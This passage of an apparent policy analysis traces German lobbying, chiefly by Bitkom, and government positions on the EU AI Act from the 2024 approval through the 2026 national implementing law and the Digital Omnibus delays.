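Wissing said he had achieved improvements that would protect small and medium-sized companies from disproportionate requirements. Ersen and colleagues noted that he gave no details. He could hardly have obtained major changes in January. According to Bertuzzi, the negotiators had already closed the operative articles, and governments could at most try to influence the recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of an EU law. Belgium then asked governments to accept or reject the text as it stood. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* quotes a source as saying there had been few last-minute changes.

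France held out longer than Germany but also gained little. It obtained regular updates of the threshold for powerful models and a recital on business secrecy. But the leaked text that Pinsent Masons quoted already had a recital protecting trade secrets, and Sidley's summary of that text already mentioned a review of the threshold. France may have secured both points during the technical work, before the leak. Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024) concluded that France had simply backed down on the threshold and on copyright transparency.

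Wissing may have been referring to provisions from earlier in the negotiations. The economy ministry, for example, credited the government with proposing the rules on sandboxes and presented them as a benefit for small companies. If that is what he meant, he had gained nothing by holding out, since Brantner had already listed the sandboxes as a German success in December.

His ministry did make one specific request: IAPP's *EU countries vote unanimously to approve AI Act* quotes his spokesman as telling Politico that the ministry had asked the Commission "to clarify that the AI Act does not apply" to AI in medical devices. This went beyond clarification, because such devices were a standard case of a high-risk system. The request failed, and Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* treats the question as settled since May 2026, with such devices still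 under the Act's high-risk rules.

Wissing's position here was close to that of Bitkom, which had wanted the AI requirements for medical devices moved into that sector's own law. Bitkom had raised this half a year before the spokesman did, though manufacturers had good reason to take it to the ministry themselves. On 30 January, Wissing also promised to use "the maximum scope to avoid double regulation" when Germany implemented the Act, as Bloomberg's *Germany to Back EU AI Act as Digital Ministry Drops Opposition* (2024) reported. Three days later, Bitkom complained that the Act duplicated or even contradicted existing rules for medical devices and machinery.

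### What Bitkom asked for

Bitkom apparently never said in public how Germany should vote. Press reports from 9 December to 30 January, including the final week, mention no call from Bitkom to approve the deal, reject it, abstain or renegotiate. It may have lobbied ministries privately or published something that attracted no attention, but a public campaign for a German no vote would probably have made the news. Wissing was making Bitkom's argument about the model rules inside a government that mostly disagreed with him, apparently without Bitkom's open support in the weeks before the vote.

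The German AI Association (KI Bundesverband) was more forthcoming. In a statement of 26 January, it expressed some surprise at the sudden doubts about Germany's approval (KI Bundesverband, 2024). It also criticised the text, particularly the definition of AI, and thought that security policymakers should deal with the surveillance of public spaces separately. But it asked whether the Act's failure might do more damage than its adoption.

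Bitkom worried that rejecting the Act would cause delay, because European elections were due in June and a new Commission would have to take office afterwards. Companies in conventional industries that wanted to use AI products could face months of uncertainty, and the association doubted that sending a political signal justified this. It called rejection "risky" and said that lawmakers would have to clarify and adjust the Act quickly if they adopted it. Bitkom did not explicitly call on the government to vote yes, but its preference was clear.

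Bitkom may have hesitated because a rejection would have prolonged uncertainty for companies, while an endorsement would have been awkward after Rohleder's attack on the deal. The German AI Association was in a similar position, having also opposed tiers based on computing power, but it said publicly which outcome it considered more dangerous.

On 30 January, once the matter was practically decided, Bitkom's president, Ralf Wintergerst, welcomed the likely end of the "Hängepartie", or limbo, in a statement (Bitkom 2024). He said that German approval could improve the legal certainty that companies urgently needed. He added that the decisive question was how the EU and Germany would interpret and apply the rules, and that they should weigh the opportunities of AI as well as its risks.

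On 2 February, Bitkom sounded much more pessimistic. In its *Umsetzung des AI Acts entscheidet über Europas Chancen bei KI* (2024), Susanne Dehmel, a member of its management, said that the Act "in its current form" would hardly create more legal certainty. Three days earlier, Wintergerst had presented approval as a step towards that certainty, and the text had not changed since. The two statements do not quite contradict each other, because both made certainty depend on how the authorities would apply the Act. The tone may have changed because the German vote was settled and Bitkom now had reason to press the government on its next decisions.

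On 2 February, Bitkom still did not ask the ambassadors to vote no. It repeated its criticism of the "rigid and far-reaching" rules for AI models and regretted that lawmakers had made too little use of mandatory self-regulation, which could have linked the Act to the G7 code of conduct. Its demands concerned what would follow the vote. It wanted Germany to avoid unnecessary bureaucracy and to give start-ups and smaller companies much more help with the high-risk requirements. It warned that these companies would find 27 different national interpretations almost impossible to manage. Above all, it did not want Germany to push its powers of market intervention to their legal limits, as Bitkom believed Germany had done under the EU's data protection regulation.

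The economy ministry was receptive to much of this. Robert Habeck, the Green minister, promised implementation that would favour innovation, give companies legal certainty and keep structures lean. But the ministry and Bitkom still disagreed about the law itself. Habeck called it a successful balancing act, and his ministry credited the government with keeping the duties for AI models limited and simple. On the same day, Bitkom called those duties far-reaching.

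In *„Ja“ zum europäischen AI Act* (Marvi and Zorn, 2024), the SPD's two rapporteurs were relieved that the government now stood united behind the Act. In implementing it, they intended to use the freedom it left to member states, for instance to protect people better at work and against remote biometric identification. Bitkom had opposed separate national rules for AI at work since the previous summer.

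## National enforcement and amendment of the Act, 2024 to 2026

When the European Parliament approved the AI Act on 13 March 2024, Bitkom (2024) repeated its February warning that Germany must not handle the Act as it had handled the EU's data protection regulation. Wintergerst said that only 13 percent of German companies used AI, although 82 percent considered it very important for the economy's competitiveness.

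Bitkom became more specific on 21 May, the day the ministers adopted the Act. An EU regulation applies directly in Germany, but a national law has to set out which authorities enforce it and by what procedures. In *AI Act nimmt letzte Hürde* (2024), Wintergerst asked the government to propose this law soon and to use it to settle the question of a central supervisory authority, including its staff and budget.

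Bitkom had already sent a twelve-page paper to the Chancellery and the economy, justice and digital ministries on 24 March 2024, as listed in its entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, *Einführung eines praxistauglichen Durchführungsgesetzes zum AI Act* (2024). According to the entry, Bitkom wanted Germany to name its authorities quickly, not use all its powers to intervene in the market, and avoid duplicating the rules of individual sectors.

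The register shows little of what followed. Bitkom's entry had the same wording in June 2025 and June 2026, and both versions list only the paper of March 2024. All four recipients of that paper belonged to the traffic-light government. The entry therefore lists no paper on this law sent to the next government, although Bitkom commented in detail on that government's bill.

### From the traffic-light draft to a law in force

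The traffic-light coalition's economy and justice ministries (BMWK and BMJ) drafted an implementing law, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung*, but it never passed. The coalition collapsed in November 2024. After the election, the CDU/CSU and the SPD formed a government under Friedrich Merz. He had signed the July 2023 motion that criticised the traffic-light coalition for dividing responsibility for the Act. The new government created a separate digital ministry under Karsten Wildberger (CDU).

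Wildberger's ministry, the BMDS, published its own draft in September 2025, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung* (2025). The earlier draft was for a law on market surveillance and ensuring the "conformity" of AI systems, but the new title replaced conformity with "promotion of innovation". Germany had already missed the EU's deadline for naming the authorities, which the government's bill, Bundestag paper 21/4594, gives as 2 August 2025. The cabinet approved the bill only on 11 February 2026.

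The Bundestag passed an amended version on 11 June 2026. The CDU/CSU and SPD voted for it, and the AfD, Greens and Left voted against (heise online, *Bundestag passes AI law*). The Bundesrat, the chamber of the German states, let the law pass in July after a call for mediation failed (Pappelbaum, *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland*, 2026). The law appeared in the official gazette on 28 July (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026) and has been in force since 29 July.

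The main supervisor is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that also regulates telecommunications and energy networks. It receives complaints, runs a regulatory sandbox and coordinates the other authorities, as Bundesnetzagentur (2026) explained when the law took effect. It is responsible, for example, when a private employer uses AI to manage its workers. BaFin, the financial regulator, supervises AI in banks' financial services, and each state chooses the authority that supervises AI systems in its own ministries. Manufacturers in sectors with EU product rules remain under the authorities they already deal with.

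### Which of Bitkom's demands the law met

Bitkom got much of the supervisory structure it wanted, though not quickly. When the cabinet approved the bill, Wintergerst called the combination of a central agency with existing authorities "pragmatic" in Bitkom's *AI Act kommt nach Deutschland* (2026). He worried mainly about capacity. The authorities were to get slightly more than 60 additional staff, and he feared that companies would wait too long for the independent bodies that have to check many high-risk systems. Bitkom wanted supervisors to be restrained but also numerous enough to prevent delays, because companies lose money while they wait for approval.

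A Bitkom policy officer, Marvin Pawelczyk, appeared as an expert at the digital committee's hearing on 23 March. The association's written comments, Pawelczyk (2026), in *Bitkom-Stellungnahme zum Entwurf Marktüberwachungs- und Innovationsförderungsgesetz (KI-MIG)*, contain three core demands and five further ones. The coalition's amendments, all listed in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), took up little of this:

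| Bitkom's demand of March 2026 | What the Bundestag changed in June |
|---|---|
| One nationwide solution for AI in state authorities, or at least binding coordination | States stay responsible; a federal-state committee coordinates |
| A lead authority where several have powers over the same company | Nothing |
| A clause against stricter enforcement than in other EU countries | Nothing |
| Faster approval of testing bodies, building on existing accreditations | No faster procedure |
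| An expert council from business | No council; the digital committee will consult business and others twice a year |
| Limits on authorities' remote access to running AI systems | Nothing |
| Confidentiality and security rules for outside helpers of the authorities | Nothing |
| Appeals that suspend BaFin's orders unless there is an immediate danger | Nothing |

Bitkom considered the first point the most serious. It feared 16 different regimes, one for each state, and thought that the Bundesnetzagentur's coordination centre could only advise. If a company sold the same software to banks and several state governments, BaFin and each state's authority could separately demand data from it and reach different conclusions. The coalition also tasked the centre with providing training and recommendations for inspections so that the authorities apply the Act uniformly. This partly meets Bitkom's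 request for common guidance, but the recommendations are not binding.

Three days before the hearing, Wildberger gave the government's reason in his speech *Zur Durchführung der EU-Verordnung über KI* (Wildberger, 2026). He said that further centralisation might seem obvious but had to be compatible with the constitution. German states run their own administrations, so a federal agency cannot simply supervise them. Bitkom accepted this limit in principle by asking for a solution "in conformity with the constitution", but it did not explain what one would look like. The coalition also did not add a binding procedure for settling overlaps between the federal authorities, although this would presumably have been easier.

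The states apparently wanted more centralisation for AI in regulated products. In the Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung*, the Bundesrat asked for changes that seem designed to make the Bundesnetzagentur responsible for these products too. The final law left them with the existing authorities.

Bitkom and Wildberger sounded most alike when they opposed over-implementation. Wildberger told the Bundestag that the government was deliberately not proposing an expensive "Goldrandlösung", a gold-plated solution. Bitkom had used the English term "gold-plating" two days earlier and had been making the argument since February 2024. But the phrase is common in debates about EU law, and Wildberger did not grant Bitkom's demand for a legal commitment to align German supervision with other countries. He offered a lean law and left the strictness of enforcement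 to the authorities.

The coalition added two evaluations to the law, one within 18 months and a fuller one within three years. The second must consider whether companies find the supervisory structure practical and favourable to innovation. Bitkom had not asked for this in its comments, but the evaluations give it another opportunity to press its case. In Bitkom's *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026), published on the day of the vote, Susanne Dehmel called the law good news for companies but spent most of her statement on the risk of 16 different interpretations across the federal states. According to heise online, the government answered that the responsibilities of the Bundesnetzagentur and of supervisors such as BaFin could be clearly separated. This does not address Dehmel's example, AI in state authorities.

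### The objections of civil rights groups

Civil society groups criticised the law for the opposite reason. In October 2025, *Die nationale Durchführung der europäischen KI-Verordnung* (Sombetzki, 2025) had called for independent supervision of high-risk AI that the state uses in sensitive areas, and for a mandatory register showing where federal authorities use AI. After the vote, AlgorithmWatch complained that the coalition had ignored central demands of this kind. Data protection authorities had wanted to supervise the most sensitive systems themselves, but the Bundestag decided against this. It also rejected opposition motions for the transparency register and for a ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces.

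The law's register covers only high-risk systems in critical infrastructure and is not public, so a citizen cannot use it to find out whether an authority has used AI in her case. The coalition made smaller concessions, requiring that complaints to the Bundesnetzagentur be easy to submit and that the three-year evaluation take account of consumer and civil society organisations. It also offered twice-yearly consultations in the digital committee instead of the independent advisory board that critics wanted, which the critics considered insufficient.

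The law disappointed both Bitkom, which objected to how Germany divided supervision, and AlgorithmWatch, which doubted whether the supervisors were independent enough and whether the public would learn enough.

### Delaying the high-risk duties

Wildberger had meanwhile begun to question the Act itself. Table.Media reported on 27 May 2025 that he was calling for more time for companies and considered some provisions outdated. In June, he told a meeting of the EU's telecommunications ministers that Germany was "very open" to longer deadlines because the technical standards were late, according to Table.Media. Companies can use these standards to show that a high-risk system complies with the Act. Without them, companies have to work out for themselves what the general requirements mean in practice.

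The German government sent Brussels a list of requests on 23 October 2025, according to its comments in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026). The ministries had negotiated over the list for weeks, according to heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*. The government asked for a one-year delay for high-risk systems, both those in regulated products (Annex I of the Act) and those with a use listed in Annex III.

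*Position Paper on the Call for Evidence on the Digital Omnibus*, which is in the lobby register and was probably written by Bitkom, went further and called for a delay of at least 24 months because key standards were unlikely to be ready before December 2026. At the ministers' meeting in June, the Czech government had already proposed postponing parts of the Act by two years, according to heise online's *AI Regulation*.

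The European Commission presented its amending law, the Digital Omnibus, on 19 November 2025. By February 2026, Bitkom's priority was a quick decision on delaying the high-risk duties, and it asked the EU to use a fast-track procedure for this in its *Position Paper on the Digital Omnibus Package* (2026). Most of these duties would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026, whether or not the negotiators had agreed on the rest of the law.

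The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, according to the law firm Garrigues, and the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for the uses listed in Annex III were due to apply. Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to National Law Review. For AI in regulated products, the duties apply from August 2028, according to the industry federation BDI. They were originally due to apply from August 2027, so the two delays are 16 and 12 months. Germany got at least the year it had asked for in both cases, but neither delay reached the 24 months in the position paper.

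The minister, Wildberger, seems to have raised the idea of a pause at least as early as Bitkom did. He spoke publicly about one in May 2025, before Bitkom published its recommendations for simplifying the Act in June.

According to Ireland's remarks in the Council's comments, Germany also suggested extending the deadline for naming national supervisory authorities, or else temporarily holding off infringement proceedings. Germany had missed that deadline half a year earlier. On this point the government's interests differed from those of Bitkom, which had been asking since 2024 for Germany to name its authorities quickly.

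### Product law and other amendments

Bitkom raised the overlap between the AI Act and product law before the government did, starting with medical devices in 2023. Its paper *AI Act Simplification* (2025) raised the issue for every product in Annex I, which has two sections. Manufacturers of Section A products, which include machinery, toys and medical devices, have to follow both the AI Act and their sector's own law. For Section B products, such as cars and aircraft, the EU writes the AI requirements into the sector's law. Bitkom wanted to merge the sections and treat all the products like those in Section B.

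The German list of October 2025 asked for less on this point. According to heise online, the government wanted consistent terms across EU laws and cited the differences between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation as an example. *German digital ministry asks for significant softening, delays of EU AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the digital ministry also wanted existing testing bodies to assess compliance with the AI Act. Bitkom made a similar request about the German implementing law five months later.

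Merz went beyond the October list in April 2026. Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported that he promised at the Hannover trade fair to free industrial AI from the "restrictive framework of AI regulation". But the Council, according to the same article, was rejecting any weakening of the rules on industrial AI and heading for a conflict with the European Parliament. Merz was therefore closer to Parliament and Bitkom than to the common position of the EU's governments.

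The exemption in the compromise of 7 May covered only machinery. The AI Act would no longer apply directly to that sector, and the Commission would instead set AI-related health and safety requirements under machinery law (Hannover Messe, *EU Relaxes Key AI Requirements for the Mechanical Engineering Industry*, 2026). On 10 June, the Bundestag's digital committee revised the German implementing law to match this change, which the EU had not yet formally adopted. Medical devices, which Bitkom had raised first, received no such exemption.

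Taylor Wessing (2026) advised machinery manufacturers that, until new standards are available, they must still assess risks using current technical standards and consider the state of science to avoid liability. Bitkom's general demand succeeded only for machinery, which has much more political weight in Germany than most other industries in Annex I. BDI welcomed the change, and the machinery makers' own interest explains the change at least as well as Bitkom's lobbying does.

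The most contentious German request was to abolish the fundamental rights impact assessment, in which public bodies and some companies examine whom a high-risk system might harm before they use it. Heise online objected that discrimination by AI systems had been a central concern when the EU wrote the Act. It also criticised the plan to extend simplified quality management rules from companies with fewer than ten employees to those with up to 249, which would cover 99 percent of companies in the EU. This criticism is somewhat overstated, because the companies' other duties would remain in place.

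Wildberger's general defence, in his March 2026 speech, was that if Europe regulated away every risk in advance, others would set the standards and European values would have no influence on them. He also called safety "our moat", a competitive advantage in fields such as health care. That argument supports clear rules and late deadlines, but it is harder to use against an assessment meant to make AI trustworthy. The final Omnibus loosened the Act but also added prohibited practices, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes. Spain had earlier proposed a new ban, and Ireland had supported one on systems that generate sexual images of children or of people who have not consented.

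By autumn 2026 Bitkom was judging the Merz government mainly on its pace. In August, Bitkom (2026) approved of the cabinet's decision to centre its retreat on competitiveness, digital sovereignty and key technologies. On 5 October, Bitkom's *Digitalpolitik* (2026) called on the government to set priorities and move faster, because the government had begun 59 percent of its digital projects but completed only 14 percent. These figures cover digital policy as a whole and do not single out AI rules. Dehmel had commented more directly on those rules in June, when she welcomed the German law but said its success depended on whether the 16 states would apply it in the same way.
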